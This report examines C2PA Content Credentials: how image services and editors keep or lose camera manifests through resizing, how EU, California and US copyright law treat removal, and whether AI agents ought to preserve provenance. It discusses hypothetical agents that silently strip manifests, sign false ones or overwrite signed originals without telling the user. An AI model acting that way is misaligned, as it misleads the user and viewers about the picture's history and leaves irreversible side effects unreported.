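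That paper also describes what can happen after a false picture is signed. Adam Horshack demonstrated how to use a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's inspection tool still reported the signature as valid, while another conforming validator reported it as invalid. Neither tool showed the revocation, which C2PA does not require validators to check. Much like a misled agent, the camera signed a false picture with a genuine credential. A developer whose agent signs the warship picture can't count on revocation to undo the harm.

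### Whether a poor manifest is worse than none

A flawed manifest can be better than none, depending on the flaw. If the photographer signs the smaller picture with her own unlisted certificate, cites the camera's original and describes the resize accurately, viewers will see an unknown signer, but they can still read the camera's manifest, learn that a larger original exists and ask her for it. Signing with c2patool's test key removes nearly all of this advantage, because a forger could attach the same camera manifest to a different picture and sign it with the same key.

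A false manifest is worse than none, especially with a trusted signature. "No Content Credentials found" leaves viewers unsure of the picture's origin, whereas a manifest that falsely begins with `c2pa.created` gives them a wrong answer signed by a company. The error also spreads, because every later editor that follows C2PA's rules will cite the false manifest as part of the picture's history.

C2PA advises caution with files that lack credentials, but in its explainer it also warns against judging a file's trustworthiness by whether it has them. An agent that can't verify the original or describe its edit truthfully should leave the copy unsigned, even if people then treat the copy with caution.

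## Image services and editors that keep credentials through an edit

Several companies already resize pictures with Content Credentials automatically and sign the results. Most of them run image services, which take a website's full-size pictures and produce the size or format each page needs. The photographer could leave her harbour picture at full size and have such a service make the 1,200-pixel copy. The service makes the edit with its own code and signs with its own key, so the company running it knows exactly what was done to the picture and can vouch for it.

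### Signing a resize on its way to the visitor

Cloudflare, a content delivery network, added support for preserving Content Credentials to its Cloudflare Images service in February 2025. A website requests an edit by putting options such as `width=1000,quality=75,format=webp` in the image's URL. Will Allen's *Preserving content provenance by integrating Content Credentials into Cloudflare Images* describes a Nikon photograph that the service shrinks from 8,256 by 5,504 pixels to 800 by 533. Cloudflare reads the credentials before it changes any pixels. It leaves Nikon's manifest unchanged and adds a second one, which records a `c2pa.resized` action with both sets of dimensions. Cloudflare signs only the second manifest, using a certificate from DigiCert, so Nikon still vouches for the capture.

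Allen's sample manifest is too simplified for a developer to copy. It links the two manifests with a `parent_claim_id` field, where the standard uses an ingredient assertion, and it has no `c2pa.opened` action or hash of the new file. His live example is better evidence. He made a picture with OpenAI's DALL-E, had Cloudflare shrink it and published the URL so anyone could check the result. According to Allen, a public verifier still showed the whole history.

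Two other image services, ImageKit and Cloudinary, give more detail about the credentials they write. According to ImageKit's *Content Credentials (C2PA)*, the service follows C2PA's structure by keeping the source's record as a parent ingredient and listing each edit under a standard action name. ImageKit's certificate comes from an authority outside C2PA's trust list, so a verifier may report an unknown signer.

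ImageKit also adds an AI disclosure when software uses machine learning to choose where to crop, although this kind of crop generates no new pixels. A photographer who wants a square thumbnail might not expect it to carry an AI label.

Cloudinary's *Content provenance and authenticity* (2026) explains that the service adds its own signed manifest on top of any existing ones. If an earlier signature is invalid, Cloudinary marks that manifest as invalid. If it treats a hash mismatch the same way, a forger who painted a warship into the harbour picture couldn't hide the change by resizing the picture with Cloudinary.

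Cloudinary also uses a fixed rule to describe its edits. It records operations on a closed list, including changes of format and quality, as transcoding, and everything else as editing. Scaling counts as transcoding only if the customer specifies a single dimension, presumably because specifying both can squash the picture. Cloudinary can apply this rule without looking at the image because customers choose from a known set of operations, whereas an agent that writes its own code has no such list.

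### Who has to turn it on

Customers have to do something before any of these services will keep credentials. Cloudflare has a switch for each zone (usually a website). According to Cloudflare's *Preserve Content Credentials*, the service "always" discards existing credentials while the switch is off. A separate, account-wide switch covers images that customers store on Cloudflare's servers, so a publisher that uses both arrangements has to turn on both switches. The `metadata` option in each request also affects what survives, so the switch alone may not be enough.

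Cloudflare's *Transformations C2pa* documents a request that returns a zone's current C2PA setting. An agent with access to the account could make this request before it publishes anything.

Fastly, another delivery network, removes all metadata by default to keep files small. In April 2024, its reference page for the setting, *metadata*, listed only one alternative, which was to keep copyright fields in JPEGs. Fastly added a `c2pa` option in 2025. James Sherry told customers in *Trust at Scale with Fastly Image Optimizer and C2PA* that a picture's history would survive compression and format conversion. But in January 2026, the option still required both the original and the edited picture to be JPEGs, so a news site that converted its photographers' JPEGs to WebP would have lost the manifests. Customers also had to ask Fastly's support staff to enable the option.

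In August 2026, Fastly made the option to keep Content Credentials available to every Image Optimizer customer at no extra cost. It also extended the option to all the service's image formats except JPEG XL and added support for manifests up to version 2.4 of the standard. Fastly advertised the change with the words "No rework or enablement required", which customers could easily misread, because the service still strips the manifest unless the request includes `metadata=c2pa`.

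Fastly returns a warning when a client requests C2PA data and the source image has none. It documents no warning for the more harmful case, where the source image has a manifest and the default setting deletes it.

Keeping credentials makes files larger. Fastly's own manifest adds about 12.5 kilobytes plus a thumbnail, which is at least 5 per cent of a 250-kilobyte picture. On a gallery page with forty 8-kilobyte thumbnails, it would add at least 500 kilobytes to the original 320, not counting any manifests from cameras. Fastly is exploring external manifests as a remedy.

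Cloudinary has to enable C2PA for each customer, and then it preserves valid manifests automatically. ImageKit charges extra and signs only when a request includes `c2pa-true`. If the account lacks the feature, or the requested format doesn't support signing, the request fails with an error. An agent would notice that error, whereas Pillow drops credentials silently.

mod_pagespeed, the web-server module that leaves signed pictures alone rather than resize them, does this by default and needs no signing key. The cost is that someone on a phone may have to download the photographer's 5-megabyte file where 250 kilobytes would have done. The developers argue that most sites will hardly notice, because so few of their pictures are signed. This is a sensible default for a web server, but an agent that returned the original file wouldn't have done what the photographer asked.

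### What Adobe re-attaches after a crop

Adobe's Journey Optimizer B2B Edition, a program for running marketing campaigns, includes an AI Assistant that can crop a picture to requested dimensions. This example is closest to the photographer's case because an AI assistant makes the edit. According to Adobe's *C2PA metadata*, the assistant reads the picture's C2PA record before it crops, then "recreates and re-attaches" it to the result.

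Adobe does not state whether the result is a new manifest that lists the original as an ingredient, or who signs it. A copy of the old manifest would fail validation, so if the result validates, Adobe must write a new one. But the new manifest might only repeat the original's statement about AI use and omit the original manifest.

Adobe's description of composite pictures suggests this lesser result. When a user combines several images, the software builds a single C2PA element that lists each source with a generative AI action. But Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* says that a new file keeps the individual history of every source, which is how ingredients work. The same page refers readers to each program's documentation for how it handles combined images, so the narrower description probably applies here. Anyone with the software could check by cropping a signed picture and using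 c2patool to look for a `parentOf` link to the original's manifest.

The assistant may also fail to keep a camera's record at all. Adobe says the software creates no C2PA metadata when a user crops a stock photo with no generative AI information, or makes a collage of two brand photos that carry no generative AI action. Adobe may have had unsigned photos in mind, but read literally, its examples mean that the harbour picture would lose its manifest because no AI was involved in making it.

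In August 2026, Adobe began automatically attaching C2PA metadata to content that its marketing tools generate or edit with AI, and customers can't turn this off. But Adobe warns that the metadata may not survive if a user extracts a picture from a PDF or pastes it in as encoded text. The assistant can't read metadata that was lost before the picture reached it.

### Why Photo Mechanic finds it harder

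Press photographers use Photo Mechanic to copy pictures from a camera card, choose the best and add captions. Even a new caption can invalidate the camera's hash. Camera Bits (2024), the company that makes the program, announced the Provenance Locker, which protects the camera's signed record inside the photo while editors change the captions.

Photo Mechanic signs the photo before it goes to another program. Dennis Walker's *Preserving Provenance During Metadata Editing* (2024) describes the steps. Photo Mechanic recovers the original signed photo from the locker and uses it as an ingredient. It then compares the old metadata with the new, writes assertions about the changes and signs a new manifest.

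The locker presumably needs to hold only the old metadata and signature after a caption edit, because the compressed picture doesn't change. Resizing replaces it, so a locker in the photographer's website copy would have to contain her whole 5-megabyte original.

Camera Bits expected to release Photo Mechanic's Content Authenticity feature in spring 2024. Nearly two years later, Nick Didlick, a photographer at the Winter Olympics in Milan, mentioned that it was in development. The company responded in *Adding Context to the Photo Mechanic Content Authenticity Beta* that the feature was not yet in public beta and had no release date. It explained that the open-source C2PA library it relies on was not final, and that most cameras that sign photos leave out the time-stamps it considers crucial.

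Walker, who founded Camera Bits, has also given a more basic reason. PetaPixel's *Photo Mechanic to Support C2PA, Giving Photographers Proof of Authorship* (2026) reports that he wrote in a white paper that programs like Photoshop hold a photo "captive", whereas metadata software has no single chokepoint. Photoshop keeps an opened picture inside the program until the user saves or exports it, and can sign it then. In Photo Mechanic, different people may caption a photo over several rounds, and at no one moment is the edit plainly finished.

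Camera Bits does not seem to have released the feature since. Its *Photo Mechanic update with new custom keyboard shortcuts, AVIF support, and more* covers version 2026.6 and lists no C2PA feature among its highlights. Its *What’s New in Photo Mechanic®?* doesn't list one either.

In the meantime, a licence on Didlick's Sony cameras also lets him produce a report on any photo whose authenticity someone questions, as he explains in PetaPixel's *This Is How an Olympics Photographer Proves the Authenticity of His Photos* (2026). The report includes the camera settings, a small preview of the unedited picture and a 3D analysis. The report helps an editor who can contact him, but not a stranger who has only the web copy.

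### An agent in the photographer's folder

The image services make a good case that automatic edits can preserve provenance when one operator controls the edit and holds a signing key. But nearly all the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and none says how many pictures it signs or what share of its customers have turned the feature on. This makes it hard to judge how well preservation works at scale, even if the method is sound.

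An agent that can run any program is even less able than Photo Mechanic to route every change to an image through one point. Photo Mechanic at least makes its own edits and can create the locker before the first one. The photographer's agent might resize with Pillow, correct the caption with ExifTool and leave the thumbnails to a website builder. Other programs can also access the same folder, so a backup service could upload the unsigned copy before the agent has finished.

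An agent with a command line can bypass the developer's own code for resizing and signing images, perhaps only because Pillow is more familiar. A check at the end of the task would catch more lost credentials. The developer's software could list the credentialed files in the folder at the start, then look for missing or altered originals and for new pictures without manifests. It couldn't always match a new picture to its original, but it could prompt the agent to explain the changes before the agent reported success.

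Cloudflare and Fastly don't add credentials to a picture that has none, so if the agent shrinks the harbour picture with Pillow before uploading it, visitors will find no credentials even with the right settings on. If the photographer's website already uses one of these services, the agent should upload the signed original and let the service resize it. This doesn't help when she wants a smaller file in her own folder, or doesn't want to send the picture to another company.

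| System | What it reads and writes | Who signs | Formats | Does it preserve credentials by default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare Images | Keeps the existing manifest and adds one for its own edits | Cloudflare | No published list; the live example is WebP | No, the customer must turn it on |
| Fastly Image Optimizer | Keeps the existing manifest and adds a record of its own edits | Fastly | All it supports except JPEG XL | No, each request must include the `c2pa` option |
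| Cloudinary | Keeps existing manifests and adds its own | Cloudinary | AVIF, HEIC, HEIF, JPEG, PNG, SVG, TIFF, WebP | Yes, once Cloudinary has enabled C2PA for the customer |
| ImageKit | Keeps the source's record as a parent ingredient and adds its own edits | ImageKit, possibly shown as an unknown signer | The same as Cloudinary, plus GIF | No, it is a paid option on each request |
| mod_pagespeed | Finds a manifest and sends the original instead of a resized copy | Nobody; the original signature stays | JPEG and PNG | Yes |
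| Adobe Journey Optimizer B2B (crop) | Reads the record and recreates it; the use of an ingredient is unconfirmed | Not stated | No published list for crops | Yes for AI-made pictures; unclear for camera photos |
| Photo Mechanic (apparently unreleased) | Protects the signed original, then cites it as an ingredient | Not stated | JPEG in Walker's slides | Camera Bits plans it as an option |

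## Whether the law reaches unintended removal of provenance

No rule in EU law, California law or US copyright law clearly forbids software from accidentally dropping a camera's manifest, though a voluntary EU code comes close to forbidding it. C2PA's own standard is also optional, and most of the image services described above preserve credentials only if the customer asks.

Suppose the photographer hires a web designer, who has an agent resize the signed harbour picture with Pillow. The agent's developer knows that its image tools drop manifests. Neither the developer nor the designer wants to remove one, and the agent doesn't check whether the picture has one. Four rules might apply:

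| Rule | Who it binds | What it requires | Mental state | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of AI systems that generate or manipulate content | Mark the system's output as AI-generated or manipulated | None | From 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| EU code of practice, Measure 1.2 | Providers that have signed the code | Make best efforts to retain existing metadata markings | None for failing to retain a marking; intention for removing one | Alongside Article 50(2) |
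| California's AB 853 | Large online platforms | Do not strip provenance data | Knowledge | From 1 January 2027 |
| US Copyright Act, section 1202(b) | Everyone | Do not remove copyright management information | Intention to remove it, and reason to know that infringement will follow | Since 1998 |

### The AI Act's exception for ordinary edits

The AI Act defines a provider as a company or other body that develops an AI system and offers it under its own name, which includes the agent's developer. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Act also applies to providers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

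Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act doesn't mention intention or knowledge, so a provider can breach it by accident. But it requires providers to mark their own systems' output, and does not forbid them from removing a record that someone else put in the file.

Resizing an image probably triggers no duty under the EU AI Act, which exempts systems to the extent that they assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the input. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give format conversion, technical compression, minor cropping and the rescaling of a video clip as examples of exempt edits. They don't mention resizing a still image, but there is no obvious reason to treat it differently from rescaling a video.

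The guidelines also place simple data processing outside Article 50(2), and Pillow's averaging of pixels seems to fit that description. The exemption depends on what the system did to the particular content, so it doesn't matter whether the same agent can also generate pictures.

Under the guidelines, providers do not have to keep a full provenance chain, meaning a record of where the content came from and how it changed. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, a developer could reasonably rely on such clear wording.

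If the designer also asked the agent to use a generative model to remove a boat, and the removal changed the picture's meaning, the provider would have to mark the result as AI-manipulated. But a new mark with no link to the camera's manifest could satisfy Article 50(2). Viewers would then learn that AI had altered the picture, but not that a camera had taken the original.

The Commission strongly encourages online platforms and other distributors to preserve the marks that Article 50 requires. This encouragement is not binding and applies only to marks on AI content, so it would not protect a camera's manifest.

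### The retention clause in the EU code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) deals with existing metadata. Independent experts wrote the code to help companies show that they comply with Article 50, and the final version came out on 10 June. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July. Its list is public, so the designer can check whether the agent's developer has signed.

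Measure 1.2 requires providers that sign the code to make their best efforts to preserve metadata markings. When their AI system transforms marked content, they must "retain, and abstain from intentionally altering or removing, existing metadata markings" as far as is technically feasible. The code states this commitment with "will", the word it uses for mandatory measures.

The word "intentionally" applies only to altering and removing. If a library drops a marking by accident, the provider hasn't intentionally removed it but has still failed to retain it. A developer that knows its tools drop manifests and does nothing would struggle to call this its best effort, since c2patool is free. It could argue that it has no certificate for signing a new manifest, but it could get one with some money and time.

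A camera's manifest is less certain to count as a "metadata marking". The code's glossary defines marking as adding a marker to AI-generated or manipulated content so that people can detect it. The harbour picture is a real photograph, so its manifest falls outside that definition. A regulator could read Measure 1.2's reference to markings "on input data" more broadly, but the glossary is probably the better guide.

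The code is more likely to apply if the designer gives the agent an AI-generated watercolour whose manifest records its origin, because that manifest is plainly a marking. CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a repost of an IPTC article, concludes that C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's description of signed metadata.

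Even then, the developer can argue that if the AI Act exempts a resize, the code does too, because the code takes account of the Act's exceptions and the European Commission states that the code imposes no obligations beyond the Act. The counterargument is that Measure 1.2 would then offer little protection against resizing and conversion, two of the easiest ways to lose a marking. The code is only four months old, and its text does not settle the point.

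A signatory that writes a new manifest with the original as its parent should comply with Measure 1.2, which permits good-faith processing that replaces metadata to keep it accurate and functional. Signatories must also forbid users from intentionally removing markings, usually in their terms of use. The designer wouldn't break such a term by asking for a smaller picture without thinking about the manifest.

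For AI-generated images, the code normally requires signatories to add an invisible watermark as well as metadata. Together, the two must withstand recompression, downscaling and format changes as far as is technically feasible. This suits a law meant to help people recognise AI content, but it doesn't help a photographer show that her picture came from a camera.

WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, objected to the code's second draft because it made the whole provenance chain optional. The group wanted the code to require information about tools, models and the sequence of operations, while protecting personal details by default. The final code still only encourages companies to record this provenance information. Separating the two kinds of information seems workable, since an agent can redact a GPS assertion from a camera's manifest and keep the rest.

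### California's ban on knowing removal

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) requires the makers of large generative AI systems to help people identify what those systems produce. The governor signed an amending law, AB 853, on 13 October 2025. It moved the Act's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large online platforms, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025).

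One of those duties comes close to the photographer's problem. From 1 January 2027, under *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, a large online platform must not "knowingly strip" certain provenance data or digital signatures from content on the platform, to the extent technically feasible. The ban covers data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body, and C2PA should qualify.

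But the ban applies only to large platforms, meaning social networks, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and search engines that have more than 2 million monthly users and distribute content to people who didn't create it. An agent that resizes files for a web designer is none of these. The agent's developer would have to comply only if it also ran such a platform, and then only for content on that platform.

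The developer might fall into one of the Act's other classes:

- **Covered providers** make generative AI systems that are publicly accessible in California and have more than 1 million monthly users. The California Legislature requires them to offer a free tool for detecting their own systems' output, and they must also put disclosures in AI-generated content.
- **Hosting platforms** let Californians download the source code or model weights of generative AI systems. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, explains that from 2027 they must not knowingly offer a system that fails to add the required disclosures.
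- **Makers of cameras and other recording devices** must build in provenance features, starting with devices first produced for sale in California in 2028.

The maker of a popular agent that generates images could well be a covered provider. Its duties would concern the content its system creates or alters, but none of them requires it to keep a camera's manifest when the agent resizes a photo. The developer could therefore still use tools that discard the provenance record that California will require new cameras to write by default from 2028.

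Whether the law reaches platforms depends largely on what "knowingly" means. Suppose the photographer uploads her signed original to a large social network. The network shrinks every upload, and its engineers know that the software they use drops manifests. The network could still argue that it didn't know this particular picture had a manifest. Under California's Penal Code, a person acts knowingly if they know the relevant facts, even if they don't know that the act is illegal. That definition doesn't govern the AI Transparency Act, but a court might take a similar view.

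AB 853 also requires large platforms, from the same date, to check content for provenance data that follows the recognised specifications. A network that does this will know which pictures have manifests before it shrinks them, so it would have trouble claiming that it removed the manifests unknowingly. It would also have trouble arguing that preservation is technically impossible, since Cloudflare and Fastly already sell it. Neither the check nor the preservation tools help if the agent strips the manifest before uploading the picture.

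The law may change before the platform duties begin, so companies that run platforms should check the current text. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) analyses AB 2713, a bill on how users inspect provenance data, for a hearing on 16 April.

### The photographers who sued CoreLogic

Section 1202(b) of US copyright law has the broadest reach of the four rules because it applies to everyone. It protects copyright management information, which includes a work's title, the names of its author and owner, and the terms for using it. Congress passed the section in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

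Section 1202(b) protects a manifest only if it contains copyright management information. A manifest that names the photographer as the author probably qualifies, but one in which the camera recorded only its model, the time and the exposure probably doesn't. The bare Pillow script may also delete the photographer's name and copyright notice from the EXIF data, and the section would more easily cover that loss.

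To violate the section, a person must intentionally remove the information without authority from the copyright owner or the law, or distribute copies knowing that someone has done so. In a civil case, they must also know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that the removal or distribution will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" infringement.

In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied the second requirement to facts very similar to the resize. Robert Stevens and Steven Vandel photographed houses for estate agents, who uploaded the pictures to property listing services. CoreLogic made those services' software, which automatically created smaller copies so that pages would load faster. The software relied partly on other developers' image libraries that didn't preserve metadata, and the copies lost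 the photographers' names and copyright details. After the photographers sued, CoreLogic changed the software to keep the metadata.

The photographers lost without a trial, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the decision. They had argued that missing metadata could allow someone to use a photo undetected. The court held that this general possibility wasn't enough, because it exists whenever anyone removes such information. The photographers needed evidence that CoreLogic knew, or had reason to know, that infringement was likely to result. A past pattern of infringement connected with the removal could have shown this.

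The court also noted that anyone who wanted to use a photo undetected could delete the metadata themselves. The photographers had no evidence that losing the metadata had made infringement harder to police.

On the same reasoning, the agent's developer would probably win. It knows that its tools drop manifests, but this doesn't mean it has reason to expect infringement. The photographer wanted the smaller copy, so the resize isn't infringement. She would have to point to a likely infringement by somebody else. Her case would be stronger if the developer had received repeated complaints that people were publishing agent-made copies without credit.

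A photographer who regularly used Content Credentials to find or prove unauthorised copies might have better evidence than Stevens and Vandel. But the court noted that an infringer can delete a photo's metadata themselves, and the same applies to a manifest, which can be removed with a single command.

The court in *Stevens* decided the case on the likelihood of infringement, so its reasoning doesn't settle whether a developer "intentionally" removes information when it knowingly uses a library that drops it. It also leaves open whether the developer, the designer or both would be responsible for what an agent removes. The decision binds only courts within the Ninth Circuit, although courts elsewhere may follow it.

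If a photographer did meet both requirements, a court could award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation without proof of financial loss. If the court counted each picture as a separate violation, an agent that removed the credentials from 200 pictures could cost someone at least $500,000. The court may reduce the award if the violator had no reason to believe it was breaking the law.

### Later cases about AI

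Later lawsuits over section 1202(b) and AI mostly concern how companies train their models. None settles how the section applies when an agent resizes an image, though they do show that its interpretation remains unsettled.

In *Raw Story v. OpenAI* (2024), publishers claimed that OpenAI had removed authors' names and other details from news articles before training on them. A New York judge dismissed the claim because the publishers hadn't shown a concrete injury. Another judge in the same court let a similar claim go ahead in *The Intercept v. OpenAI*. The photographer might find it easier to show an injury than the *Raw Story* publishers did, because her picture is on a public website without its credentials.

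In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a California judge ruled that Meta's use of the plaintiffs' books for training was fair use. The plaintiffs' section 1202(b) claim then failed because there was no infringement for the removal of copyright information to conceal. This is consistent with *Stevens* and would help a developer whose agent made only authorised copies.

*Doe v. GitHub* raised a different question, whether section 1202(b) requires identical copies. In 2024, a California judge dismissed a claim that GitHub's coding assistant reproduced programmers' code without its copyright information, because the output wasn't identical to the original. He then allowed an early appeal to the Ninth Circuit on that question. An identical-copy requirement could matter to the photographer, since resizing changes nearly every pixel value. But a smaller copy of the whole picture is much closer to the original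 than a model's partial imitation of someone's code, and a court could reasonably treat it as the same work.

### Whether checking for a manifest adds legal risk

Because some of these rules depend on knowledge, a developer might think it safer not to check for manifests. If the agent finds a manifest in the harbour picture and drops it anyway, the developer can no longer claim that nobody could have known, and the photographer's lawyer would use the agent's log as evidence.

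This is a weak reason not to check. California's ban doesn't cover the developer, and the platforms it does cover will have to look for provenance data anyway. Under section 1202(b), the log would help show that the removal was knowing, and perhaps intentional, but the photographer would still have to show that infringement was likely. For a signatory to the EU code, a check would be evidence of best efforts if the agent acted on the result.

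Telling the designer about the loss should reduce the risk further. If the agent reports that the web copy has no credentials and that the original is unchanged, the developer is harder to accuse of helping to conceal anything. The designer can then ask the photographer for permission to publish the copy without credentials. If she gives it, the removal has the copyright owner's authority, and section 1202(b) no longer applies to it.

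## Whether an agent should preserve provenance by default

The law mostly leaves accidental loss to the people who build and use agents, so they have to decide for themselves what an agent should do. An agent that preserves provenance by default looks for a manifest before it edits a picture. If it finds one, it carries the history into the new file, even though nobody mentioned it. The argument for this default has four premises:

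1. Losing the record harms someone.
2. A person who asks for a resize has not agreed to lose the record.
3. The agent can avoid the loss at reasonable cost.
4. No stronger interest favours dropping the record.

All four are true when a newspaper's agent that has its own signing certificate shrinks a press photograph. For many other pictures, at least one is doubtful, and the last can be badly wrong.

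### What a missing credential tells a viewer

Losing the credentials harms the photographer only if someone treats her web copy differently because it has none. C2PA advises readers to be cautious about files without credentials, but so few pictures have them that readers would have to be cautious about nearly every picture. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the more modest claim that a manifest is evidence when it is present and that its absence shows nothing either way.

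A viewer can learn something from a missing credential only if genuine and AI-made pictures lack credentials at different rates. On his blog, Sean Goedecke argues that almost all signed images are AI-generated, because image generators sign their output and, when he wrote, only one phone, Google's Pixel 10, signed photos by default. If he is right, a missing credential is slight evidence that a picture is genuine.

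A small calculation shows why. Take a viewer who starts out thinking that a picture is equally likely to be a real photograph or AI-made. Let *g* be the share of genuine photographs that reach viewers without credentials, and *a* the share of AI images that do. When the viewer finds no credentials, the chance that the picture is AI-made becomes:

a / (a + g)

The shares in this table are invented, since nobody has good figures for them:

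| Situation | Genuine photos without credentials | AI images without credentials | Chance that a picture without credentials is AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cameras sign | 99% | 70% | 41% |
| Most cameras sign | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Most cameras sign, but careless edits strip half the signed photos | 55% | 90% | 62% |

In the top row, which is closest to the present, the photographer loses little when an agent drops her manifest. In the middle row, dropping it makes her genuine picture look like a probable fake. Goedecke thinks it realistic that every camera and phone will eventually sign its images. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), Young, Vaughan and colleagues expect that people may grow more sceptical of files without provenance as they see more files that have it. They worry about how this would affect people who film human rights abuses without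 provenance tools.

If agents routinely strip credentials from genuine photographs, they could harm other people as well as the photographers. A missing credential would no longer be a useful warning, because forgeries without credentials would be hard to distinguish from genuine photographs that lost theirs through careless processing.

### Who loses

Today, a stranger who doubts the harbour picture can't check the web copy without writing to the photographer. This is her main loss, though it matters little until someone disputes the picture. Young and colleagues note that people already use AI-detection results to dismiss authentic content, and a camera's signed record would be good evidence against such claims.

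A newsroom loses time when a picture editor receives only the 1,200-pixel copy and has to ask for the original. If the photographer is still at sea at the page's deadline, the editor may use another picture.

When an AI-generated image loses its manifest, the viewer is harmed most, because the manifest may be the only disclosure that a model made the picture. The person who asked for the resize may welcome the loss, but can't consent to it on the viewer's behalf.

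Losing the record harms people, though for most pictures the harm is close to nothing. An agent can't tell which pictures people will argue about later. If the harbour picture becomes evidence in a dispute two years from now, nobody can put the record back into the copies that have already spread. The user is unlikely to think of the manifest while it can still be preserved, which is a good reason to have a default at all.

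### Whether a watermark makes the manifest dispensable

Someone might object that the manifest doesn't need to survive because software can find it again. C2PA's soft bindings exist for this purpose. Awan and Collomosse (2026), in *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describe how the usual recovery system works:

1. Before publication, software hides a watermark containing a short identifier in the pixels. A copy of the signed manifest goes into a repository.
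2. When someone later finds the picture without its manifest, a detector reads the identifier from the pixels.
3. A shared ledger links the identifier to the manifest's address.
4. The software computes a fingerprint of the picture and compares it with the fingerprint in the manifest. If they are too far apart, someone has probably copied the watermark from another picture, and the software rejects the match.

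The test used 1,000 photographs and five mild edits: JPEG compression at two quality settings, a 5 per cent crop, and small increases in brightness and in contrast. The watermark was still readable in all 5,000 edited pictures. The test also included 2,000 fakes, made by moving identifiers onto the wrong pictures. The best fingerprint detected all of them, while one from a general image-recognition model detected only 21 per cent.

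The test didn't include resizing, so it doesn't show whether the watermark would survive shrinking a picture to 30 per cent of its original width. The photographer's original may not have a watermark anyway, because C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* recommends that tools add soft bindings, such as watermarks, only if the user opts in. Even with a watermark, recovery fails if the repository has closed or the viewer has no access to a detector. Young and colleagues advise against opening detectors to the public without further safeguards, because attackers can query a detector repeatedly to learn how to defeat it.

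The Microsoft report also gives a more basic answer to the objection. It examines 60 combinations of results that a checker could get from a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint. Only 20 gave high confidence, and in all of those, either the file had a valid manifest that matched it or the watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file.

The resized harbour picture fails both tests. If it had a watermark, the watermark would lead to the camera's manifest, but the hash in that manifest belongs to the larger original file. Young and colleagues class this kind of result as low confidence. They recommend showing such results only to forensic investigators, because ordinary users might trust them too much.

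A watermark could help an expert trace the web copy to its original, but it wouldn't give visitors to the photographer's website any provenance information to read. Young and colleagues recommend that AI companies use manifests and watermarks together. An agent therefore still has to write the new manifest, and the watermark is a backup in case that manifest gets lost.

### Whether a request to resize is consent

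A photographer who asks for a smaller picture agrees to lose fine detail, because no smaller picture could keep it. But she loses the manifest because of the library the agent chose, and she probably doesn't know this happens. C2PA tells publishers that most members of the public won't be familiar with the standard yet.

AI developers publish standards for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in late 2025, says a model working on its own should stay within the scope the user agreed to, keep side effects small, prefer steps the user can reverse, and tell the user about effects they might not expect. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies more on general professional conduct. It says Claude should respect standards the user hasn't spelled out, stay within the scope of the task, volunteer information the user would want, and be honest about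 what it did and didn't do.

Both documents are general, so applying them to a manifest takes some interpretation. An agent that overwrites the only signed original causes a side effect in OpenAI's sense, and the user can't reverse it. If the agent saves an unsigned copy next to the original, it destroys nothing, but the copy is worse than it could have been. That fits more naturally under Anthropic's point about unspoken standards. Under either document, the agent should tell the photographer about the loss, but it is less clear that either requires the agent to preserve the manifest.

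The same standards also count against adding a manifest without telling the user. If the agent signs the smaller picture and doesn't mention it, the photographer publishes whatever the camera recorded and a statement that an AI agent handled her work, though she asked for neither. She may also rely on resizing to remove her location, as photographers who use simple tools have done for years without thinking about it.

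An agent can't assume that a user wants to keep the camera's manifest just because the file has one. Someone who paid extra for a signing camera and turned the feature on probably does, but someone whose phone signs every photo by default may never have heard of Content Credentials.

A request to resize therefore isn't consent to removing the record or to extending it. Preserving it is still the better guess for most pictures, because the photographer could have published the original with the same camera record in it. That guess may be wrong, but if the agent's final message says what it did with the record, she can correct it before publishing.

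### What the agent can afford

An agent with c2patool and a certificate can preserve one picture's provenance record by running a few extra commands and adding some kilobytes to the file. Without a certificate, it can't give the resized picture credentials that a stranger would have much reason to trust. Many agents today therefore can't avoid the loss with reasonable effort and expense.

Nearly all agents can at least check an image for a C2PA manifest, leave the original unchanged and report that the copy has no credentials.

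Preserving credentials also risks writing a false manifest, so a developer shouldn't tell a model to preserve them unless the tools make it easy to produce a correct one.

A manifest differs from most other invisible properties of an image because its loss is invisible, nobody can recreate it from the picture, and strangers may rely on it. A lost colour profile usually shows up as wrong colours, and a wrong file date rarely misleads anyone. Few other properties meet all three conditions, so an agent that preserves manifests by default shouldn't have to preserve a long list of other properties too.

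### When the record puts someone in danger

The strongest reason to drop a manifest is to protect the people who made the picture. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, launched in Geneva on 8 July 2026, examines how provenance systems could expose journalists, filmmakers and human rights workers. It uses seven scenarios, according to WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*.

Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* reproduces several examples. In one, a documentary filmmaker enters her name when she installs her editing software. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the setting that stops this is in an advanced panel she has never opened. When she sends a clip of a labour dispute to a press freedom group anonymously, the file still contains her name.

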